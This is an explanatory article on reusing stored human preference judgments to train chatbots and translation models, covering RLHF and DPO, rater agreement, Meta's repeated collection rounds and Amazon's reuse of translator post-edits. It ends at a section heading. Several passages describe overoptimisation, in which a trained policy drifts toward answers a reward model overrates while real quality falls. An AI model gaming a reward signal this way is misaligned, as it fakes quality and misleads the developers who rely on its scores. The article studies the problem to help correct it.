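# Reusing Stored Human Judgments to Train AI: Staleness, Inconsistency and Changing Preferences

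## What a stored judgment is and how it can stop being valid

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgments. A person may choose the better of two responses to the same question, score a response, or correct it. A *stored judgment* is any such comparison, rating or correction kept for later use. It may be reused years later, with a newer model, a revised rulebook, different users or another task. Often it is still useful. But if something relevant has changed since the rater gave it, so that training on it can teach a new model the wrong behavior, the judgment is *stale*.

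### From the rater's screen to the trained model

In an invented example, a user asks how to keep basil fresh, and a model writes two responses. Response A recommends, in two sentences, keeping it in a glass of water on the counter. Response B gives the same advice in six paragraphs, with a history of the herb. A paid rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label "A" make up a *preference pair*, and a collection of such pairs or ratings is a *preference dataset*.

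A stored judgment holds little information. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters often mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the mark to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert also points out that the winner need not be correct, only better than the response it was compared with. So the label "A" gives no information about a third response that a newer model might write.

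The best-known account of the next steps is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single score for a response instead of more text. Then they trained the chatbot itself to write responses that score well. The chatbot is called the *policy* when it is seen as a distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

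Choices become scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1 and the chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. As Lambert notes, only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged.

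The reward model learns its scores by minimising a loss, averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the one the rater rejected. The loss is higher the less the reward model's scores agree with the rater's choice. If the model scores y_w 1 point higher than y_l, the loss is 0.31. If it scores y_w 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the scores to reduce it. The formula has no term for the label's date, the rater or the rater's instructions, so a label from five years ago counts as much as one from yesterday.

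Random wavering by raters does limited damage here. If they choose A over B in 73 of 100 tries, the average penalty is lowest when A scores 1 higher than B. The wavering narrows the gap between the scores but doesn't change their order. A large batch of outdated labels is worse because it can reverse the order.

In the last step the developer trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

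The expression on the left is the average score of the policy's responses. The developer subtracts the *KL penalty* from it. This penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probability distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the chatbot before this stage. Lambert describes the penalty as zero when the two models produce identical outputs. The number β sets its weight. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy now writes ten times as often as the reference model did loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from its score.

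The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. This matters a good deal for old judgments because scores for responses very different from those the raters saw are extrapolations, and a policy trained to maximise them will tend to produce responses whose scores are too high.

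Rafailov and colleagues went on to remove the separate reward model. In their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the developer trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The derivation starts from the objective above. Its best solution takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the reference probability, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores, the extra term cancels, which leaves

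$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The preferred response should gain more probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The implied gap is 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, and the implied chance that a rater would choose the preferred response is 53%. Each update gives extra weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it gives an outdated label the most influence when the label conflicts most with what the policy has otherwise learned.

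### Old responses and new models

DPO trains the policy on the exact text of the stored responses, whichever model wrote them. *On-policy data* are judgments of responses written by the current model or a close predecessor, and *off-policy data* are judgments of responses written by other or older models. Reinforcement learning researchers reserve "on-policy" for data from the latest version of the policy. *Distribution shift* is the general term for a mismatch between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is now given.

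Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO expecting that people would want to reuse public datasets and would often lack the model that had written the responses. In those cases, they first trained a stand-in reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the stand-in and the original model.

Researchers still disagree about how much it matters which model wrote the responses. According to Lambert, work on Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024, suggested that at least some responses need to come from the model being trained. A year later, the developers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, acted on the theory that the contrast in quality within a pair matters more than who wrote it. Both teams took every preferred response from a large Qwen 3 model and every rejected one from a tiny Qwen 3 model. No human raters judged those pairs, so they provide little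 evidence about how long human labels stay valid, but they do suggest that "off-policy" and "stale" should not be treated as the same thing.

### Why developers reuse judgments

Fresh judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, and buyers commonly throw out a good part of the early batches. Outside the big companies, it is hard to get human data at all. As of 2026, Lambert finds no open model released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public human datasets for released models are the chipmaker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Vendors' default contracts often forbid publishing the data.

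Many smaller teams therefore use AI-written feedback or download a ready-made reward model. Using a downloaded model is also a form of reuse, because its scores depend on whatever judgments its makers had. Developers in 2026 do much of their training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, but they still need human opinion because no program can check which of two explanations is kinder or clearer.

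### Five causes of failure

*The responses have changed.* A restaurant review written before the new chef arrived is still accurate, but it describes a meal that is no longer served. Similarly, the basil label trains a model to avoid six-paragraph rambles. The label is still true, but it doesn't help if the current model never rambles and instead gives wrong storage temperatures.

*The rules have changed.* A teacher takes off marks for writing in the first person, and the next year the school drops that rule. The marks she gave first-person essays were correct at the time but are now too low. In preference data, the rules are the written instructions that raters follow.

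*The situation differs.* Someone who takes the motorway to work every Monday may want the coast road on a Sunday with visitors, even though nothing about the driver has changed. Likewise, the two-sentence basil answer suits a cook with wet hands, but a botany student might well pick the six paragraphs.

*The rater answers inconsistently.* A person choosing between two nearly identical shades of white paint picks one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and could pick either on Wednesday.

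*The rater's preference has changed.* A man who took sugar in his coffee for twenty years gives it up and now refuses it whenever it is offered. Such a lasting change is called *preference drift*.

Several of these can affect the same record. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course built on the textbook, Lambert lists preferences that drift "during and after labeling" alongside preferences that depend on context and framing. Lambert sees their instability as a problem for the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

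Developers can detect changes in the responses or the rules by comparing model versions or reading the old instructions next to the new ones. They can also detect a difference in situation if someone recorded it. Inconsistency and drift are harder to tell apart, because in both cases a person may give a different answer to the same question.

Suppose a rater's stored label is A, and a year later she picks B. Perhaps she is close to indifferent and picks A 60% of the time, both then and now, in which case she would pick A and then B 24% of the time. Or perhaps her preference has drifted, and she picked A 95% of the time last year but picks it 5% of the time today, in which case she would pick A and then B 90% of the time. The stored label is one draw from last year's probability, and either history could easily have produced it. It is a guide to this year's probability only if her preference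 has stayed much the same, which we can't tell from the label alone. Even with the second answer, the evidence for drift is only suggestive. Several answers at each date would settle the matter. Three out of five for A both times points to wavering, while five out of five and then none out of five points to a changed preference. Averaging old and new answers works well for wavering, but it works badly for drift because it mixes in a preference the person no longer holds.

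A rater may also have had no preference to begin with. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that raters sometimes answer only because the task requires an answer, and sometimes form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. They concede that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable views. Their test for stability over time requires raters to judge the same items in more than one session, so it cannot be run on a dataset with only one label per pair.

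### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is *percent agreement*: the number of items that received the same answer twice, divided by the number of items. It flatters the raters when one answer is much commoner than the other, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns in a guide to such measures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement that chance alone would give, worked out from how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no better than chance, and negative for worse. Suppose two raters each sort 100 responses into "safe" and "unsafe", and differ on ten of them, five in each direction:

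| Batch | Both "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Raters differ | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all safe | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Even mix | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the first batch each rater says "safe" 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The raters agree on 90% of the responses but never agree that a response is unsafe. The correction for chance is usually smaller for preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed 72.6% of the time; if the raters chose the left and right response equally often, kappa is about 0.45.

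These figures describe *inter-annotator agreement*, which compares different people. *Test-retest agreement* compares one person's answers to the same item on two occasions, using the same formulas. The systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that researchers working with language data rarely report it. The two kinds of agreement can differ widely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters who saw a pair of responses again in reversed order changed their ratings by at most one point on a five-point scale, although agreement between raters was modest. Test-retest agreement can also be low. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had a single expert relabel passages of Sumerian myth after gaps of five weeks to ten months, and the kappa between the expert's own labels was only 0.17 to 0.29.

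A high self-agreement score does not guarantee that the judgment measures the right thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers will be consistent, but she will be rating something other than what the developer asked about. The interval between ratings also matters. After a day, raters may remember their earlier answers, and after a year their preferences may have changed, so a single interval cannot separate the effects of memory, wavering and drift. Comparing two intervals helps. If raters match their own earlier answers 85% of the time after a month and 84% after a year, wavering accounts for nearly all the mismatch. A fall to 65% after a year would suggest drift, provided that the responses, the instructions and the situation had stayed the same.

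## Meta's repeated rounds of preference collection and the value of older rounds

Meta has published two detailed accounts of repeatedly collecting human preferences for successive versions of a chatbot. The first covers Llama 2, an open model from 2023 whose chat version learned from 14 weekly batches of comparisons. The second, from March 2026, covers 15 generations of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both teams already had plenty of judgments but kept collecting new ones, because training changes the responses a chatbot writes, and the stored judgments were about its older responses. Both teams also kept training on the old judgments, but it is harder to establish whether that helped.

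### How a policy leaves its judgments behind

Suppose the chatbot from the basil example writes three kinds of answer. Before training, 60% of its answers are short and correct, 39% run to six paragraphs, and 1% are too curt to be useful ("Water."). A developer samples pairs of answers and pays for 1,000 comparisons, of which only about 20 include a curt answer. The reward model correctly learns from the other comparisons that shorter is better, and it scores the six-paragraph answers 0 and the short, correct ones 1. It has very little evidence about curt answers, so it extends the pattern and scores them 1.5, whereas raters would score them −1.

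The developer now trains the policy to score well. The table shows the best policy under a strong KL penalty (β = 0.25) and a weaker one (β = 0.1), calculated with the formula from the DPO derivation.

| | Before training | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 60% | 88% | 29% |
| Six paragraphs | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| Curt and useless | 1% | 11% | 71% |
| Average score from the reward model | 0.62 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
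| Average score raters would give | 0.59 | 0.77 | −0.42 |

At first, training stops the policy from rambling, and raters would like its answers better. With a weaker penalty, the policy shifts to answers that the reward model overrates, and a kind of answer that used to appear once in 100 makes up most of the output. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. The reward model's average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was steadily improving.

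All 1,000 labels are still true. But if the developer sampled new pairs from the policy in the right-hand column, 92% would include a curt answer, while the stored set has about 20 such pairs. Training itself causes this distribution shift, so a judgment can become stale within a day of being collected.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows that the age of the labels matters little here. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split one dataset at random into halves, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, although both had been fitted to equally old labels.

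### Early remedies

The obvious remedy is to ask raters about the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model, train the policy again and repeat. This is *iterated RLHF*. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tried a continuous version with GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT. While the policy was training, raters chose the best of four of its current outputs, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected up to that point. For comparison, the team trained another policy with the same number of labels, 60,000, all about the original model's outputs.

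Raters preferred the summaries from the continuously updated policy for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). The new labels made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. However, results varied a lot by chance between training runs. On Reddit posts, a policy with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 labels 60% of the time, so a 64% win is weaker evidence for continuous updating than it seems.

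Continuous collection was also a nuisance to run. A bug in any part stopped everything, and by the time the team spotted a careless rater, the reward model had already trained on some of that rater's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting in batches instead, and later developers mostly did.

Anthropic collected a new batch of preferences roughly every week. Bai and colleagues mixed each batch with the existing data, trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, and had raters judge the new policies' responses. They kept several versions in use at once to keep the data varied, because RLHF tends to make a policy's output less varied. They also tested their final reward model on pairs it had not seen. It predicted the rater's choice 74% of the time for pairs from the earliest models, 70% for pairs from an intermediate group, and 67% for pairs from the newest policies.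 The newer responses were better, and two good responses are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. Staleness can't explain the decline, since the model had trained on other pairs from all three groups.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta collected preferences on a much larger scale for *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Each rater wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356. All batches together had 1,418,091. Over this period, the team trained five successive RLHF versions. Before each round of tuning, it had raters compare responses from the latest version, reasoning that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses unlike those it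 has seen.

Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving model, which increasingly gave raters two good responses. They also asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, which may have contributed.

Near-ties drag down a reward model's measured accuracy. The team held 1,000 pairs out of each batch for testing, and on the helpfulness pairs its helpfulness reward model matched the rater as follows:

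| Rater's mark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

In a hypothetical early batch, these four marks make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the pairs, and in a late batch the proportions are reversed. The same reward model would score 70% on the early batch and 62% on the late one without having gone stale.

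Meta's results on other people's data support this reading. The helpfulness reward model, which had also trained on public datasets, scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 80.0% on a Stanford collection drawn from online forums, but only 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test, which contained the kind of responses it was built to judge. A drop in accuracy from an old batch to a new one is therefore weak evidence of staleness unless the analysis accounts for how hard the pairs are.

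### Fifteen generations of a character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built on Llama 3.1 that lets users chat with invented characters. Meta tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by March 2025, one every three to six weeks. It aimed to increase engagement, measured by how many users came back to chat (breadth) and how much they chatted (depth). The best of the public releases raised breadth by 8.8% and another raised depth by 19.4%, both compared with the version then in use.

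Human raters supplied the main training signal. In the *static* task, a rater read a finished conversation and ranked alternative final replies by how engaging they were. In the *interactive* task, the rater chatted with the character and ranked two replies at every turn. After each new batch, Meta trained another reward model on everything collected so far. Nie and colleagues then tested four of these reward models on four batches from late 2024. Each cell in the table below shows accuracy on static pairs, then on interactive pairs.

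| Reward model's newest training data | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch | All data to 29 Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 | 65.2 / 57.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 | 67.2 / 62.7 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 | 72.0 / 63.2 |
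| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 | 74.6 / 65.0 |

On batches collected after its training data ended, a reward model scored about 55 to 60% on static pairs, with one result of 61.9%, and about 50 to 55% on interactive pairs, where guessing would give 50% on either type. On its own newest batch, the December model scored 74.2% on static pairs and 66.9% on interactive pairs. Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversation brings a larger distribution shift or is a harder task. A larger shift is plausible because the new model also writes the earlier turns in a live chat, so both the replies and the conversation leading up to them are unfamiliar to an old reward model.

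The most useful comparison is down a column, because every reward model in it is tested on the same batch. Near-ties and careless labels in the December batch lower the scores of the November and December models equally. Training on that batch raised accuracy on it by 12.3 points for both static and interactive pairs. The October and November batches show similar jumps, of 15 and 17 points on static pairs and 14 and 12 points on interactive pairs. These gains came mostly from training on the particular batch being tested rather than from having more data, since adding the October batch changed the static score on the September batch from 72.5% to 71.5%.

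The meaning of the gain depends on whether Meta also trained on the pairs used for the same-batch scores. If Meta held them out, as Touvron and colleagues had done, the gain measures what the older reward model could not have learned about the newer conversations. If it did not, part of the gain comes from memorizing those pairs. Nie and colleagues do not specify. They say they kept the conversations for evaluating their chatbots separate from the training data, but that is a different test.

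The evidence for memorisation is mixed. A 70-billion-parameter model that had memorised its labels would probably match them far more than 74% of the time. But the scores on later batches do not fall steadily with distance. The September model scored 57.2% on static pairs from October, 55.8% on those from November and 57.5% on those from December. If the policy had been moving steadily away from the September responses, accuracy should have kept dropping. The interactive scores were already at chance, so they had no room to drop. An immediate fall followed by a flat line would fit same-batch scores that included some memorised pairs. It would also fit a milder explanation, in which each batch has its own peculiarities, such as a new product feature or a different selection of conversations, and all unseen batches differ from the training batch by about the same amount.

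The steady rise in the last column is less informative than it looks, because that column's test set contains all four batches and each successive reward model was trained on more of them.

Changes to the instructions for raters probably play a minor part. According to Nie and colleagues, consistent instructions kept new batches from hurting performance on old ones. They revised the instructions after November 2024 to reduce the use of emoji, but an older reward model did best on the December batch, which was the most likely to reflect that change.

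### Noise and difficulty

Even with the new batch in its training data, the December model failed to match raters' choices on a quarter of static pairs and a third of interactive ones. A reward model can't match labels that raters themselves would not reproduce. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, a single rater would pick the more popular response about 84% of the time, and that would be the highest accuracy a reward model could reach.

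Meta measured the effect of noise by having three raters judge each pair of responses in a set taken from user conversations. Nie and colleagues built two test sets, one with a single label drawn at random for each pair and one with only the pairs on which all three raters agreed. A baseline reward model that hadn't been trained on these pairs scored 59.0% on the single labels and 66.8% on the unanimous ones. After training on unanimous pairs, it scored 59.0% and 70.9%. The training had helped, but the improvement didn't appear on the single labels because they were too noisy. Unanimous pairs are also easier to judge, so the gap of 8 to 12 points between the two test sets reflects both rater error and how close the responses were in quality.

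This experiment also gives some reason to doubt the big table. Trained reward models never scored above 61.5% on single labels they had not seen, far below the 72 to 75% in the static same-batch cells. The data differ, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it makes it more likely that the same-batch scores were computed on pairs that included training pairs or were unusually clean.

The error on the static pairs from December can still be roughly divided by cause. The November model got 38.1% of them wrong, and training on the batch removed 12.3 points of that error, about a third. This reduction reflects staleness plus an unknown amount of memorization. The remaining 25.8 points are presumably mostly noise and difficulty, though some may be staleness that one round of training failed to repair. On the interactive pairs, training removed less, about a quarter of the error. A developer who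 attributed the whole fall from 74.2% to 55 or 60% to staleness would overstate its effect, and would sometimes buy new labels when asking three raters about the same pair would be more useful.

### An over-optimised release

The twelfth version shows the basil problem in a commercial product. On user conversations, the reward model scored this version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any release. On internal test conversations, the figure was 43.7%. When Meta gave the model to users, the breadth of engagement did not change and the depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and they set a limit of 65% on such win rates, with 60% as the ideal.

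Their own results do not fit that limit very well. The eleventh and fourteenth versions had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% on user conversations, and both were among the most successful releases. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of conversation looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for the failed version, 11 for the fourteenth and 3 for the eleventh.

### Should old rounds stay in the training data?

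Meta's experience with Llama 2 is a reason to keep older judgments even if the newest ones fit the current model best. Up to the third RLHF version, the team fine-tuned each new model only on the best responses from its immediate predecessor. The models got better overall, but the third version had become worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then brought back the best responses from all earlier versions. It reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures. The team reused old responses with reward-model scores, so the episode concerns old text more than old human labels.

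Touvron and colleagues kept all 14 batches of helpfulness comparisons and added public datasets, including Anthropic's, which they had first used as a stopgap while their own collection got going. They saw no harm from the outside data and hoped it would make the reward model harder to exploit. Keeping the early batches added little to the total because later batches were much larger. The first four weeks supplied only 6% of all comparisons, while the last three supplied 45%.

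In a controlled experiment at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from early, intermediate and new models. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Replacing two thirds of the old data with newer data therefore helped, but the researchers didn't train a third policy on new data alone, so the experiment can't show whether keeping the remaining third helped or hurt.

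Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, supplied the missing comparison in a simulation. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the simulated judge labelled them. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main runs and 160 million in others, learned from the labels, and a policy with 410 million parameters trained against the small reward model. The researchers ran four rounds, mostly with eight repetitions, and compared three ways of assembling the training data:

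| Method | Data for the reward model in round four |
|---|---|
| Latest only | The 1,000 newest comparisons |
| Concatenation | All 4,000 or so comparisons |
| Sampling | About 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from the four rounds |

Because the judge was a model, Wolf and colleagues could score every policy by the judge's standard. With a single round of labels, policies improved at first, then collapsed to negative scores as they moved far from their starting point. All three methods prevented the collapse. Concatenation gave the best policies, particularly at moderate distances from the starting point, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth with all three methods.

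Concatenation had four times as much data as the other methods by the end, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its lead to the quantity. Comparing sampling with latest-only is a fairer test of old data against new, because their totals are equal. Three quarters of the sampled data came from earlier policies, which did no harm and may have helped a little. So in this setting an old comparison was worth about as much as a new one, provided that the mixture included some new ones. The study has no run with 4,000 new comparisons in the final round, which might have beaten concatenation but would have required four times as many new labels.

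Two other forms of reuse did less well than pooling labels from every round. One was to keep the old reward models and average their scores. With the smallest reward models, this was no better than using the newest one alone, though with larger ones it came close to pooling by the fourth round. The other was to continue training the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the original chatbot. Policies that had overoptimised early often failed to recover, even with an updated reward model.

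The simulation's judge applies the same standard in every round, whereas a company's guidelines can change and new raters can have different preferences. Every old label is exactly the one the judge would give today, so the experiment tests only the effect of changes in the responses being judged. With human raters, concatenating the rounds would also accumulate labels that people no longer endorse, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly that would cancel out the benefit of the extra data.

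### Reweighting old judgments

Keeping all the old pairs doesn't oblige a developer to count them equally. In the basil example, the 1,000 stored comparisons include about a dozen in which a rater chose between a short answer and a curt one. Those are the pairs that matter once the policy has turned curt, and the other 988 drown them out. *Importance weighting*, an established statistical technique, makes the relevant pairs count for more. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to reward models. They multiply the loss for each stored pair by

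$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Each pair's weight is the probability that the current policy would write both responses, divided by the probability that the original policy would. For the right-hand column of the basil table, a pair with one short and one curt answer gets a weight of 34, while a pair with a short answer and a six-paragraph answer gets a weight near zero. A reward model retrained with these weights would learn, mainly from the dozen relevant pairs, that raters dislike curt answers, without any new labels.

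This weighting makes training less stable. A pair of curt answers turns up only about once in 10,000 pairs but would get a weight of about 5,000, so it would dominate training if it were in the data. The probabilities of whole paragraphs vary far more than those in this toy example, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments. With that exponent, a pair that is a million times more likely under the new policy counts only 1.4% more than an ordinary one.

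Their procedure alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the same labels with recalculated weights. They also move the anchor of the KL penalty, so that the policy stays near its most recent version instead of the original chatbot. On Reddit summaries, with a one-billion-parameter policy, standard RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time and the corrected method 73.6%, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points. Another model acted as rater and judge throughout, as in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

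It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights. In a separate single run on the summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time, moving the anchor alone raised this to 67.5%, and the complete method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came from a change that leaves the stored judgments as they were, as one would expect when the weights are so heavily flattened.

The method also requires the developer to calculate how likely the original policy was to write each stored response. A company can do this if it has archived its models, but it is impossible for a public dataset whose responses came from unknown models. Another requirement is that raters' preferences have stayed the same. The full ratio includes two probabilities that a rater prefers the winning response, one for the new situation and one for the old, and Ackermann and colleagues cancel them on the assumption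 that they are equal. If the raters or their instructions have changed, the terms do not cancel, and the method gives extra weight to outdated opinions about the responses the policy now writes most.

### Task and training stage

The balance between old and new data also depends on the task. New labels helped OpenAI's early summarisers but made no difference to its story continuations, for which 5,000 labels on the original model's outputs were already enough. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed very little data. The amount of data also mattered in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, where DPO did better with few labels, and worse with more, than methods that sample new responses and score them with a reward model.

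Nie and colleagues used older data early in training Meta's character model and recent data later. They mixed data from the original Llama 3.1 into the first stages, supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of DPO, to preserve general abilities such as mathematics. They used DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they wanted prompts from recent conversations, and they tested this choice on the public. Starting from the same model, they trained one version with conversations from the latest release and another with conversations from earlier releases. Engagement with the version trained on recent conversations was 10.6% higher in depth and 1.6% higher in breadth.

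The stale data in that test was the conversations, since the policy wrote its own replies during training and no rater had judged them. An old conversation preserves the habits of the model that took part in it, and the new policy picks up those habits. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the reward model's input, so that using them could not raise the reward. The policy's use of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply in 120 training steps, and they traced the increase to emoji in earlier turns of the conversations.

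Meta released new models so often that few labels stayed on-policy for long. A vendor contract of the kind Lambert describes takes about six weeks to deliver, and Meta rarely went that long without replacing its character model. Some of the judgments from such a contract would therefore be about a retired model by the time they arrived.

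## Amazon's use of translation corrections written for an older system

Meta collected fresh comparisons whenever it replaced its chatbot. Amazon's translation team, whose systems handle millions of text segments a month, considers that too expensive, but it has a large stock of corrections that translators made to the output of older systems. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) used these corrections to train GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI much stronger than the systems the translators were correcting.

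### Corrections that keep the old wording

In *post-editing*, a translator corrects a machine-translated draft. Each correction yields a preference pair at no extra cost, with the corrected text as the preferred response and the draft as the rejected one. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argued in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that these pairs are reliable because the editor writes the correction to improve on the draft. Like Amazon, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues reused post-edits, drawing on corporate corrections in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* to teach a model which of several valid terms fits the context.

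The drawback is that a corrected translation keeps much of the original draft's wording. For 24,220 English-Hindi segments, Dhaipule and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each system's output into the translator's correction. The old system's output needed about 43 edits per 100 words, and the new model's needed about 52. The correction was closer to the old output in 55% of segments and closer to the new output in 24%. These figures measure similarity, not quality. The team did not score the corrections themselves, so the evidence that they are worse than the new model's output is indirect.

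The paper defines staleness relative to a particular policy. Let K be a set of quality dimensions and Q_k(x, y) the quality of translation y of source text x on dimension k. As before, y_w is the preferred response, here the correction, and y_b is a response from the current policy. A preference dataset is stale for that policy if, for a non-negligible share of its examples, there is a small subset S of K such that

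$$Q_k(x,y_w)>Q_k(x,y_b)\ \text{ for } k\in S,\qquad Q_k(x,y_w)<Q_k(x,y_b)\ \text{ for } k\in K\setminus S$$

A correction can therefore be fresh for one model but stale for its successor. The team does not specify what counts as "small" or "non-negligible" in its definition, or report how many of its examples meet that definition.

Amazon's Hindi style guide recommends everyday words, including English ones written in Hindi script, over formal vocabulary derived from Sanskrit. An invented example, with English in place of Hindi, shows the pattern. Suppose the source sentence is "Enter your **postcode** to see delivery dates."

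- Old system: "Input the postal **code** of yourself for beholding delivery date."
- Translator's correction: "Enter the postal **code** of yourself for seeing delivery date."
- New model: "Kindly furnish your **postcode** to ascertain delivery dates."

| Score out of 10 | Old system | Correction | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Terminology | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Fluency | 2 | 5 | 9 |
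| Accuracy | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Formatting | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Here S contains only style. The translator was right to prefer the correction to the old output, and would still be right today. But a model that learned to write like the correction would improve on style and get worse on four other dimensions. The useful information is in the edit, which replaced two stilted words with plain ones.

### Why DPO can fail on such pairs

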